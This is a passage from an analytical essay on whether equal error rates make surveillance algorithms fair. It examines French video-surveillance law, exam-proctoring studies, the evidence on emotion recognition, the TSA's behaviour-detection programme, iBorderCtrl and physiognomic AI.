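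La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, reports that the Constitutional Council rejected an extension of the experiment in April 2025 on procedural grounds, because MPs had attached it to an unrelated transport security bill. Parliament later extended the experiment to 2027, and in July 2026 it adopted a broader security law, RIPOST, which extends the experiment to the end of 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

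The new law also widens the experiment. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government proposed adding political events, such as international summits, and buildings or public places at particular risk, such as tourist sites. The interior minister would list these buildings and places by order. The government argued that evaluators would learn more from more varied and frequent use. The purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm, and the software may still look only for "predetermined events".

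La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents any real public debate. The group objects that officials interpret the risks very broadly and have already used them to justify surveillance at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. It adds that authorisations of up to three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could become almost permanent. A big concert is a plausible terrorist target, so the examples are less damning than the group suggests. The objection to indefinite renewal is stronger. Staff can tolerate some rules for one crowded evening, such as flagging anyone who stays in a certain area, but such a rule would catch different people if it ran outside the same building every day for a year.

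### Describing the behaviour in words

TfL needed days of rehearsals to teach its software a new behaviour. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can make such rehearsals unnecessary. *AnyAnomaly* (2025), by Sunghyun Ahn and colleagues, describes a system in which the user types the event to look for and a ready-made model, without further training, scores how closely each stretch of video matches it. Nvidia, the chip maker, offers developers a toolkit for building similar alerts for live cameras.

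An operator can now change the norm by editing a sentence. Equal error rates for "person climbing over a ticket gate" would be little evidence of equal error rates for "person behaving as if they have no ticket". Unlike the first description, the second names no specific act, so the model has to infer what people without tickets look like from whatever associations it acquired from its training data. An auditor would also struggle to count errors for the second description, since two people watching the same recording could reasonably disagree about whether it fitted.

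Written descriptions have an advantage over thousands of labelled clips because the public can read them. A transport operator could publish its prompts, log every change and retest the system after each one. If it also banned words such as "suspicious" in its prompts and required staff to name a visible act, the remaining disputes would be about which acts should trigger an alert.

### Labels that few people dispute

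Some labels are much harder to object to. An experimental system at Custom House, a station on London's Docklands Light Railway, alerts control room staff to objects on the rails, including people who have jumped or fallen, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*. Whether someone is on the track is a matter of fact, and almost everybody would want staff to know. The same is true of a fire or an elderly man who has collapsed on a staircase.

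The critics' argument is much weaker for such labels, and error rates matter a great deal. If a fall detector missed wheelchair users' falls more often than other people's, wheelchair users would wait longer for help, and a parity test would reveal the difference in error rates.

However, people can agree that something is dangerous without having a good rule for detecting it. Falls and fires were among the least disputed targets of the French experiment, and the software did worst on them. It confused fires with car headlights, illuminated signs and, at sunrise and sunset, fountains. In Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Because the software detects a body at floor level, it also had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down. The rough sleepers at Willesden Green set off alerts for the same reason.

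More contested labels could be decided democratically, as French politicians have tried to do. Socialist members of the Assemblée nationale proposed restricting detection to abandoned luggage and fires, and only for the duration of the 2030 Winter Games. Another amendment included a warning that poorly audited systems could lead the authorities to treat people differently in public space without any explicit basis in law. In debates like these, supporters have to defend each item on the list, whereas a supplier who sets a default of ten minutes never has to defend it. But the people most likely to meet the definition of loitering are few and often don't vote, so a majority could adopt a norm whose burden falls almost entirely on others. It would help to consult homeless people and those who work with them before setting the rule, and to publish who the alerts turned out to be about.

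In 1992, Chicago's elected council passed an ordinance against street gangs that defined loitering as "to remain in any one place with no apparent purpose". Over three years, police used it to issue more than 89,000 orders to disperse and make more than 42,000 arrests. The US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1999 because it was too vague and left too much to the judgement of individual officers. A camera that flags anyone who stays in one place for 15 minutes would answer that objection by applying one precise rule to everybody, but it would still flag people who have nowhere else to sit.

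## What has exam monitoring software shown?

Remote proctoring software applies precise rules of this kind to students taking exams at home. Looking away from the screen, leaving the chair or talking can each raise a flag, and a flag can lead to a misconduct investigation and even expulsion. Remote proctoring spread quickly when the pandemic closed exam halls, and in a 2020 poll 54 per cent of educational institutions said they used it.

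Students make two easily confused complaints about the software. Some say it cannot find their faces because their skin is dark. Others say it detects their behaviour correctly but treats harmless behaviour as a sign of cheating. Equal error rates would address the first complaint much better than the second.

### From login to accusation

*Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020) describes how a typical system works. Before the exam, the student installs a program or browser extension and gives it control of the webcam and microphone. The student holds an identity card up to the camera, and a person or an algorithm compares the photograph with the student's face. Some programs also require the student to sweep the camera around the room.

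During the exam, the software may block other browser tabs, record the screen and log keystrokes. A face detector checks that one face is in view. Behaviour classifiers, trained on thousands of videos, look for eye and head movements that seem to go with cheating, such as repeated glances away from the screen. The microphone picks up voices. The software flags possible signs of cheating and often combines the flags into a score, so an instructor knows whose recording to check first.

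In some systems a live proctor can intervene during the exam, while in others people look only afterwards. According to HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *F.A.Q*, the university's reviewers check only the moments when the software detected "abnormal behaviour". Under the procedure in Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring*, a reviewer who suspects fraud sends a report to the examination board, which investigates and decides.

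### Faces the detector missed

In the autumn of 2020, the University of Louisville monitored exams with Respondus Monitor, which rates each recording as low, medium or high priority for review. For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) collected the reports that instructors received on 357 students in four large science courses. They classified each student's skin tone from a photograph taken at the start of the exam. When two researchers classified the same 40 photographs on a six-point scale, they agreed only 47 per cent of the time, so the team merged the six points into three groups.

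| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags make up about four fifths of the gap in flags between students with darker and lighter skin, which suggests that the face detector caused most of it. Women with darker skin fared worst, with 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score, although the software rated 82 per cent of all students as low priority.

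The team then watched the 298 recordings that were still available to see whether the students' behaviour explained the difference. They found signs of possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student, and no significant differences between groups in how often students moved out of view or covered their faces. Students with darker skin more often had light coming from behind or from the side, which makes a face harder to detect and may explain part of the gap. The team did not count how many times each student actually left the frame, so they could not calculate a false positive rate for that flag. But they saw so little cheating that nearly all the flags must have been false alarms about cheating.

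These results describe one product as it was in 2020, and the company may have retrained its detector since. A parity test works well here because whether a student's face is in front of the camera is a matter of fact.

The identity check can fail too. Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, could not log in to a practice bar exam because the software, Examplify, could not identify his face. The software gave poor lighting as the reason. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*, he tried again in his bathroom, the brightest room in his flat, and came to suspect that his dark skin was the cause.

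Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Watching the watchers* that Examplify used a publicly available face recognition model. They tested it on four collections of photographs, and on average it rejected the right person in 11 per cent of comparisons. In one large collection of images from the web, it wrongly rejected 20 per cent of Black people's photographs and 13 per cent of white people's. In another, the rates were 23 and 22 per cent. In a collection of government photographs, they were 0.6 per cent for Black people and 1.1 per cent for white people, so an auditor who used only that collection would have concluded that the model slightly favoured Black students.

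Errors also rose when the lighting changed or the person's head was turned. A test on well-lit portraits is therefore a poor guide to how well the software works for students in their bedrooms. Burgess and colleagues did not observe real exams, so their figures do not show how many students Examplify locked out.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, had similar trouble with the program Proctorio. It sometimes ejected her from exams with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The university denied any discrimination, and Proctorio said an external investigation had found nothing wrong with its software. In July 2022 she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

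In December the institute decided that she had presented enough facts to support a suspicion of discrimination. It gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. In October 2023 the institute ruled, in a non-binding decision, that the software had not discriminated against her. *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*, from the university's independent news outlet Ad Valvas, reports that the university had shown her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. Given the pressure of the pandemic, the institute did not fault the university for relying on Proctorio's own information instead of testing the software.

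Pocornie won on another point. The university took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises to her but describes this finding only as a failure to handle the complaint with "sufficient care".

The ruling settled only the question of why one student could not log in. Measuring how often Proctorio's detector fails on darker skin would require tests on many people, which a student cannot run herself. If glasses caused some of the failures, people who wear them have a separate complaint that a comparison by skin tone would not reveal.

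### Keeping still for the camera

Shea Swauger, an academic librarian, argued in *Our Bodies Encoded*, published in Hybrid Pedagogy, that the software "encodes my body as either normal or suspicious". In his view, the body it treats as normal is white, male, able-bodied and neurotypical, and belongs to somebody with no children to look after. A rule against leaving the camera's view catches people who need the toilet often or have to take medication. A rule against noise catches parents, and gaze tracking catches students with nystagmus, a condition that makes the eyes move involuntarily. Holding an identity card steady in front of the camera takes fine motor control that some disabled students lack.

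Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* that part of the software's scoring measures "abnormalities" by how far a student's behaviour differs from the group average. A student who rocks in her chair would count as abnormal if the others sat still, whatever her reason for rocking.

Swauger goes further and calls the software an example of the "Eugenic Gaze", because it compares people with an ideal body and threatens to exclude those who differ. The term overstates what a flag does, since an instructor can dismiss it. He relies on what the default settings would flag and on a few students' experiences, and gives no error rates.

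Interviews with disabled students support the more modest part of his case. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 students at American colleges who had official exam accommodations, such as extra time, and had taken a monitored exam in the previous two years. One student's exam was ended halfway through because she had reached the maximum number of flags. She had been clicking on a screen magnifier and leaning forward to see. When she explained this, the live proctor replied that flagging her was simply the procedure. She was allowed to retake the exam, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often.

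Other students described the effort it took to avoid being flagged. One had previously been flagged for stimming, the repetitive movement that some autistic people and others use to regulate themselves, and worried that he would lose marks for involuntary movements. Another could not find a way to contact the proctor and finished the exam in a wet incontinence pad. Seven of the 16 said that anxiety about being monitored, or the effort of controlling their movements, had made it harder to concentrate.

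Most of the students accepted or understood giving up some privacy to prevent cheating, and one mentioned classmates who openly used ChatGPT for their work. One student liked not being able to see the proctor. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common these experiences are, and the interviewers did not compare the students' flags with those of students without disabilities.

Comparing false positive rates for disabled and other students might still miss part of the harm. A disabled student who suppresses her movements throughout an exam may get no more flags than anyone else. An audit would then find equal rates, even though disabled students had worked much harder to avoid being flagged.

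### Why disability does not fit a group comparison

Equal error rates can only be checked by comparing groups. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that disability is badly suited to this because disabilities appear in many different ways, or not at all. Many people also choose when to disclose a disability, or do not regard themselves as disabled, so even careful records would be inconsistent.

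Suppose exam monitoring software flags 10 per cent of 1,000 honest students without disabilities. Of another 100 honest students who are disabled, 90 have disabilities that do not affect what the camera records, and the software flags nine of them. The other ten have conditions that affect their gaze or movement, and it flags eight. An audit would report a modest gap, with false positive rates of 17 per cent for disabled students and 10 per cent for everyone else. It would not show the 80 per cent rate among students whose conditions affect their gaze or movement.

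The university could then raise the threshold for disabled students until the software flagged only ten of the 100, which would make the two groups' rates equal. But if the eight had the highest scores, the software would still flag them, and only students whose disabilities had never caused them trouble with the software would benefit.

Comparing error rates across narrower groups is sensible but difficult, because few students at any one university have nystagmus or a tic disorder, and a test on five people provides little evidence. Yoder-Himes and colleagues noticed a few students with visual impairments in their data and concluded that studying such groups would require far more students, from several universities. Testers could instead recruit volunteers who use magnifiers, rock back and forth or cannot hold a steady gaze, and count how often the software flags them, without asking for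 anyone's diagnosis.

That test would reveal the problem but wouldn't make it easy to fix. The software treats looking away as a sign that a student is reading notes. If a student cannot control her gaze, looking away isn't evidence of that, so the sensible remedy is to turn off that measure for her. This is an individual adjustment, like extra time, and it may require her to disclose a condition she would rather keep private. One student Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed made such an arrangement with her college's disability office and took her exams without video.

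Bennett and Keyes do not discuss exams, but one of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's expressions and movements. More varied training data might help it to recognise autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, but would not settle who should have the power to diagnose or whether an early diagnosis helps the child. They conclude that researchers should focus on justice, meaning how institutions distribute power, and that it is "highly dangerous" to centre the discussion on fairness. The Louisville study is a reason to doubt the second claim, because a simple comparison of groups exposed a serious fault. Bennett and Keyes themselves call applying a principle of fairness "an improvement over inaction".

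### Six students told to cheat

These harms might be justified if the software caught cheats. Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio at the University of Twente with 30 computer science students, all paid volunteers, who sat a mock exam. The researchers told six to cheat and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Staff who did not know anyone's role then reviewed the recordings.

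Proctorio gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or more as high. No student reached 60, so the software flagged none of the six cheats or 24 honest students. The human reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student.

With its default settings, Proctorio had equal error rates across groups only because it flagged nobody. An audit of false positives alone would have found no errors.

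Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. Another Dutch university recommends that staff review the fifth of students with the highest suspicion levels. Only one of the six cheats was in that fifth, about as many as staff would expect to find by picking a fifth of students at random. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of who had cheated to adjust the settings for each cheat in turn, three of the six stayed outside the top fifth.

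The experiment was small, with only six cheats. A system that catches four in ten cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty. The volunteers also had more technical skill than most students, could plan together and had no marks at stake. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that a Proctorio spokesperson cited three other studies, which he called "multi-disciplinary and with a more robust sample size".

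The Louisville recordings suggest that the problem extends beyond computer scientists and Proctorio. Of the 12 students who showed signs of possible cheating, Respondus Monitor rated eight as low priority, two as medium and two (17 per cent) as high. It rated 13 per cent of all students as high. If high ratings were as common in the surviving recordings as in the full set, about 38 of the 298 had one, and only about 5 per cent of those showed signs of possible cheating. The reviewers also worked from video, so they would have missed any cheating that the camera could not show.

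Police can defend an imperfect face recognition system by pointing to the wanted people it finds. A university whose monitoring software misses most cheats has no comparable benefit to weigh against wrongly flagging honest students, even if it does so at equal rates across groups.

### Whether the camera deters cheating

Universities have good reasons to prevent cheating. Coghlan and colleagues point out that cheating makes qualifications less credible and is unfair to honest students, who may feel pressure to cheat as well. Remote exams also help people who live far away, have limited mobility or look after children. Some disabled students might prefer the software to travelling to an exam hall.

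The best defence of the software is that it deters cheating even if it seldom detects it. Most of the volunteers at Twente thought it would deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which works because people believe in it, and cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 per cent after the courses introduced Respondus Monitor. Less cheating is a plausible explanation for the drop, but so is anxiety, which the interviews with disabled students give some reason to take seriously.

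*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* compares grades in a Dutch economics programme and finds no convincing evidence that students cheat more in proctored exams at home than in proctored exams in a hall. This supports supervised home exams in general, but it does not show that gaze tracking helps prevent cheating, since students may behave honestly just because a camera is on.

If deterrence is the main benefit, a university could keep the camera and turn off the flags for gaze, movement and sound. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group live, without recording, and expect this to deter cheating equally well. It would take more staff time, and students would still have a stranger looking into their homes. Swauger would rather avoid surveillance by setting questions that require students to draw on personal experience or apply ideas in an unusual context,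 although chatbots have since made such questions easier to cheat on.

### What human reviewers can correct

Companies also reply that the software only raises flags and a person makes the decision. Some have claimed that software is less biased than people. According to *Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring*, Proctorio's website stated from January 2019 that its software "eliminates human error [and] bias". In April 2021, within days of a US Federal Trade Commission warning about such claims, the company changed the wording to "attempts to remove", and it later deleted the sentence.

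Human review can help, because an instructor who opens a recording marked "missing from frame" and sees a Black student working quietly can dismiss the flag in seconds. According to official records at Louisville, the software was never the main evidence in a reported cheating case and was supporting evidence in only three. But some instructors told the researchers that colleagues often relied on the software to identify cheating and seldom reported these cases to the university, so the records may omit the decisions that matter most.

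Other flags are harder to judge. Coghlan and colleagues doubt that an instructor can interpret a slight change in lighting or a low voice, and warn that people tend to trust automated judgements too much. The reviewers at Twente found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments the software had marked. Reviewers who work like this can clear honest students, but they examine some students much more closely than others. If the software flags one group five times as often as another, instructors will look for misconduct in that group five times as often and will probably find more, even if both groups cheat at the same rate.

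Review after the exam also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. An invigilator who sees two students whispering in an exam hall can tell them to stop without accusing anyone. Software that flags the same moment for later review leaves a record that a student may have to explain weeks afterwards. Some of the students interviewed by Kwapisz and colleagues tried to prevent this by explaining each movement aloud to the camera. One held up her painkillers, described what she was doing and sometimes also emailed her instructor afterwards.

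## What does equal accuracy mean when a face does not reveal what is inferred?

The exam software tested at Twente had equal error rates across groups because, at its default settings, it flagged nobody. A device that flagged people at random would also have equal error rates, but its failure would be harder to notice.

Suppose an airport buys a detector of hostile intent that does not use its camera images and instead flags one passenger in five at random. A thousand people from each of two groups walk past it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that an unrealistically high number of them have hostile intent.

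| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With hostile intent | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged among them | 20 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Without hostile intent | 900 | 980 |
| Flagged among them | 180 (20%) | 196 (20%) |
| Precision | 10% | 2% |

The true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 20 per cent in each group, so the detector satisfies parity. But a flag gives an officer no new information about the passenger, because precision in each group equals the base rate. A flag makes it more likely that someone has the property only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate, which parity does not require. Equal error rates are therefore useful only if the device can detect the property it is meant to detect.

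Defenders of parity can accept all this, and might add that random selection is a fair way to decide whom to search and that airports use it openly. But a passenger searched because a machine classified him as hostile has been accused of something, not just delayed as he would be by a random search.

An invalid device would be worse if its error rates were also unequal. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion classifiers, and both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Equalising the scores would have removed that disparity, but the software might still have been wrong about who was angry.

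### How often angry people scowl

Many emotion classifiers rely on the idea that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and have similarly distinctive expressions for disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this idea in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how often angry people scowl, which is the true positive rate, and how often people who are not angry don't scowl, which is 100 per cent minus the false positive rate. They also asked whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations, and whether independent evidence confirms that the person is angry. By the convention they adopted, a rate of 70 to 90 per cent is strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent is moderate and 20 to 39 per cent is weak.

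The largest meta-analysis cited covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. Most studies did not report how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion, so the false positive rate is largely unknown.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passengers are angry and 22 per cent of them, or 11, are scowling. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the other 950, or 95, are scowling because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. A scowl then raises the chance that a passenger is angry from 5 to about 10 per cent, and a system that flagged every scowling passenger as angry would be wrong about nine in ten of them.

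Smiles are not much more reliable as signs of emotion. In one study of winning judo fighters, only 25 of 119 produced the kind of smile that supposedly shows genuine happiness. Their smiling depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

Counting errors requires a correct answer, which is also hard to establish. According to Barrett and colleagues, no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity consistently distinguishes one emotion from another, so researchers rely on what people report feeling, what a situation ought to make them feel, or what observers think they feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, warn that researchers have confused studying how people express feelings with studying how observers respond to faces. Software trained on photographs that annotators labelled "angry" learns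 to predict which faces annotators would call angry, whether or not the people photographed felt angry.

Software is better at detecting the movements themselves. On well-lit, posed photographs, its labels match those of expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time, although its accuracy was below 83 per cent in a 2017 competition using everyday images. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions". An auditor can check "brows lowered", like any label for a visible act, against the picture, but cannot check "angry" that way.

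### The case for reading faces

Supporters of the traditional view also have a large body of evidence. The psychologist Paul Ekman showed photographs of faces to people in New Guinea and elsewhere, who matched the faces to the six emotions more often than chance would predict. According to *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, researchers have replicated this result more than a hundred times.

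Barrett and colleagues reply that participants usually chose from a short list of emotion words, which inflates agreement. When Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea could answer more freely, they saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal recognition among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Most of the photographs also showed posed faces. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* compares reading a posed face to reading a "human emoticon", whereas everyday faces are more ambiguous.

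*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a more recent defence, drops the six stereotypes and analyses 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to evocative videos. Facial movements predicted 12 dimensions of what viewers said they felt. Similar movements tended to accompany similar feelings in all three regions, although the movements often differed in intensity in Japan. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, which Barrett and colleagues don't deny.

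The same research found very large differences between individuals, however, and surveillance is about individuals. An average over many faces can be informative even when each face is a poor guide. If r is the correlation between one person's expression and a feeling that everyone in an audience shares, and people's quirks are independent, the correlation for the average of n faces is

r(n) = √[r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/n)].

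In the meta-analysis of 76 studies, the correlation between emotion and facial expression was about 0.31. Averaging 100 faces would raise it to about 0.96, because individual differences in expression would mostly cancel out. A film studio could therefore use this technology to learn which scenes frighten audiences, but a police officer using it would learn little about the person in front of him.

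Knowing the situation can help a viewer interpret a face. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes a close-up of a woman whose face looks very different once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Even professional actors portraying detailed scenarios did not use the same face each time for a given emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) had even moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

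### Watching passengers for signs of deception

Security agencies have tried to infer whether a person means harm, which is harder than inferring emotion. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By 2012 the TSA employed about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. It had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

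The human officers followed a procedure much like a classifier's. They learned 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception, watched each passenger for under 30 seconds and awarded points. A passenger whose points passed a threshold underwent a search and a supposedly casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the points then passed a higher threshold or if they found something such as a forged document.

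GAO examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of whether people can detect lies from behaviour. Observers were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Trained people did no better than untrained ones. Many people expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but experiments suggest that liars move them less.

If observers are equally accurate with liars and honest people, 54 per cent accuracy means they correctly flag 54 per cent of liars and wrongly flag 46 per cent of honest people. If one passenger in 10,000 were hiding a plan to do harm, the proportion among flagged passengers would be about 1.2 in 10,000. Making those rates equal across groups would not make the flags much more useful.

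A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, reported a better result for SPOT. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. But GAO found that the comparison was unfair. The officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers chosen for their behaviour also started the search with a points total near the threshold for calling the police, while those chosen at random started with few or no points. Since only passengers referred to the police could be arrested, the study's design accounted for part of the difference in arrests. Some officers also did not select at random, and those at one airport called out whatever numbers came to mind.

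The study also counted forged documents, prohibited items and arrests as signs of high risk, although the programme's purpose was to find people who meant to attack aviation. At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for searches and 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Someone with an outstanding warrant may well be nervous near police officers, but catching that person does not show that officers can use nervousness to identify terrorists.

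Officers applied the signs inconsistently. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that some signs were open to interpretation. Software could apply the signs more consistently, but that would not show that they indicate what is inferred from them.

GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes, and they attributed the original result more to "profiling" than to behaviour. Comparing groups can therefore show that a method that appears to detect intentions is responding to appearance.

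Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit SPOT's funding and called its statistical analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had first repeated the department's analysis with the same data and techniques. It argued that the TSA should show that the method works before spending more on it, but did not claim to have proved that SPOT failed. GAO's position is reasonable for a programme that had already subjected tens of thousands of people to searches.

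### An animated border guard

GAO noted more promising research that combined behavioural signs with automated analysis or with interview techniques such as unexpected questions. The EU spent about €4.5 million on a similar attempt, iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and planned trials at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before a journey, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would analyse small facial movements and score each answer for deception. A human border guard would see the results together with other checks and make the final decision.

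In an early laboratory test, the developers asked about 30 volunteers to tell the truth or to lie about the contents of a suitcase, and the software classified roughly three quarters of them correctly. The developers expected it to improve. But few people at a border lie about anything serious, so with an error rate of a quarter, most of the travellers it flagged would be honest. If 100 of 100,000 travellers were lying, the software would flag 75 of them and about 24,975 honest travellers, so 0.3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

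Even three quarters is a doubtful estimate, because so few people took part and the liars had been told to lie. A volunteer who lies about a suitcase risks nothing, while an honest traveller may be terrified of being sent back. The sample was also far too small to compare error rates by ethnicity, since each group would have included only a few honest people.

A journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered every question honestly. It judged 4 of her 16 answers to be lies, a false positive rate of one in four, although a single interview can't establish the system's overall rate. Outsiders have had trouble learning more. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but the EU's courts allowed the funding agency to withhold many of them.

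### The return of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the old practice of judging character from appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century. An article from McGill University describes a modern version, an app that told the writer, based on his selfie, that he was "a watchful, steady guardian" with a face like Dwight Eisenhower's. Such an app could flatter every group equally, and many people would find its descriptions accurate.

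In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) use the title term for software that infers or ranks people's character, abilities, social group or future from their bodies or behaviour, and they want lawmakers to ban it. They argue that "subjecting everyone to physiognomy equally and transparently also misses the point", because the injustice lies in judging people this way at all. They think better training data would only make the practice look respectable. They are equally scornful of human review, which they compare to letting phrenologists measure skulls as long as a supervisor is present.

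They also argue that these systems are no better at prediction than random number generators. That is plausible for some products but too sweeping as a general claim. In a 2018 study that they cite, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tested software on pairs of dating-site photographs, one of a gay man and one of a straight man, and it identified the gay man 81 per cent of the time. Critics showed that much of the signal could come from grooming, glasses and camera angle, so the result is poor evidence that facial structure reveals sexuality. But a government that persecutes gay people might use such software regardless of why it worked.

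Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI very broadly. They include facial recognition, yet software that matches a passer-by to a custody photograph need not infer anything about his character. Their argument applies much better to software that labels him dangerous. They expect critics to accuse them of grouping harmless technologies with harmful ones, and answer that many common technologies rest on physiognomic ideas.

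### Three objections that need different answers

Critics often say at the same time that inferences from faces fail, that they work only for some people, and that making them would be wrong even if they worked. These objections are compatible, but they depend on different evidence.

Tests can settle whether an inference fails. The evidence is worst for detecting lies by watching people, which observers do barely better than chance. It is better for emotion, where faces are a weak guide to what an individual feels and a stronger guide to averages. Equal error rates are no reason to use a system until its developer shows that it identifies people's feelings or intentions in realistic conditions. That requires checking its results against evidence other than an observer's opinion of people's faces.

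Comparing error rates across groups is most useful when an inference works only in some cultures. Suppose people in one country smile less intensely when they are equally happy. Software with a threshold set for another country would more often fail to detect their happiness, and comparing true positive rates would reveal the gap. Developers could then adjust the threshold or restrict where the software is used. But comparing groups would not reveal errors that a setting causes equally in every group. If bright sunlight makes people scowl, software monitoring a sunny street could wrongly label people of every ethnicity as angry at the same rate.

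Greater accuracy does not address the objection that inferring someone's emotions would be morally wrong even if it worked. An employee may reasonably object to her manager knowing whenever she is bored or resentful, and she has more to fear from accurate software. The EU has banned emotion inference at work except for medical or safety reasons. People who share her objection need not oppose every use, since a patient who cannot speak might welcome software that recognises pain.

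Making emotion recognition more accurate can strengthen the objection that it is intrusive. Barrett and colleagues suggest that researchers might identify emotions better by following individuals across many situations and recording their faces, voices, posture, heart rates and brain activity. Volunteers in a study can agree to this, but a police force or employer that collected the same data to correct its software's mistakes would have to watch people far more closely than it does now.

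## What harm can a system do when it makes no mistakes?

More accurate software doesn't help an employee who doesn't want her manager to know that she is bored. Other objections to surveillance are like hers if they would still apply to a system that flagged everyone with the property sought and nobody else. Such a system would satisfy parity and have 100 per cent precision in every group, so equal error rates would no longer conflict with equal precision, and any harm it did could not come from mistakes.

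Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, proposes a milder version of this test for COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending. He asks whether using it would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts could still have detained people before trial for crimes they might never commit, and defendants would still have struggled to understand or challenge their scores. Narayanan claims only that these objections deserve a debate of their own, not that they are decisive.

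A fair test must also count the benefits of perfect accuracy. A perfect camera would recognise every missing child and every violent fugitive on its watchlist who walked past, so its defenders would have a stronger case for using it than police have now.

### A perfect camera in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police's cameras at North End in Croydon raised 421 alerts, one of which the force recorded as false. A perfect system would have avoided only that alert, and would also have caught the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Nobody knows how many they missed, but if it was half, as with the Essex cameras in the Cambridge study, a perfect system would have raised about 840 alerts. Police could then have stopped twice as many people, all correctly identified.

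The watchlist includes people who are obeying court orders, as well as people wanted for crimes such as rape, whose arrest few would regret. If a man obeying his order passed the cameras on ten days, a perfect system would produce ten alerts, whereas the real one might sometimes miss him. Perfect accuracy also would not reduce the scanning. At North End, the police scanned about 2,600 faces for each arrest.

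### Privacy and public protest

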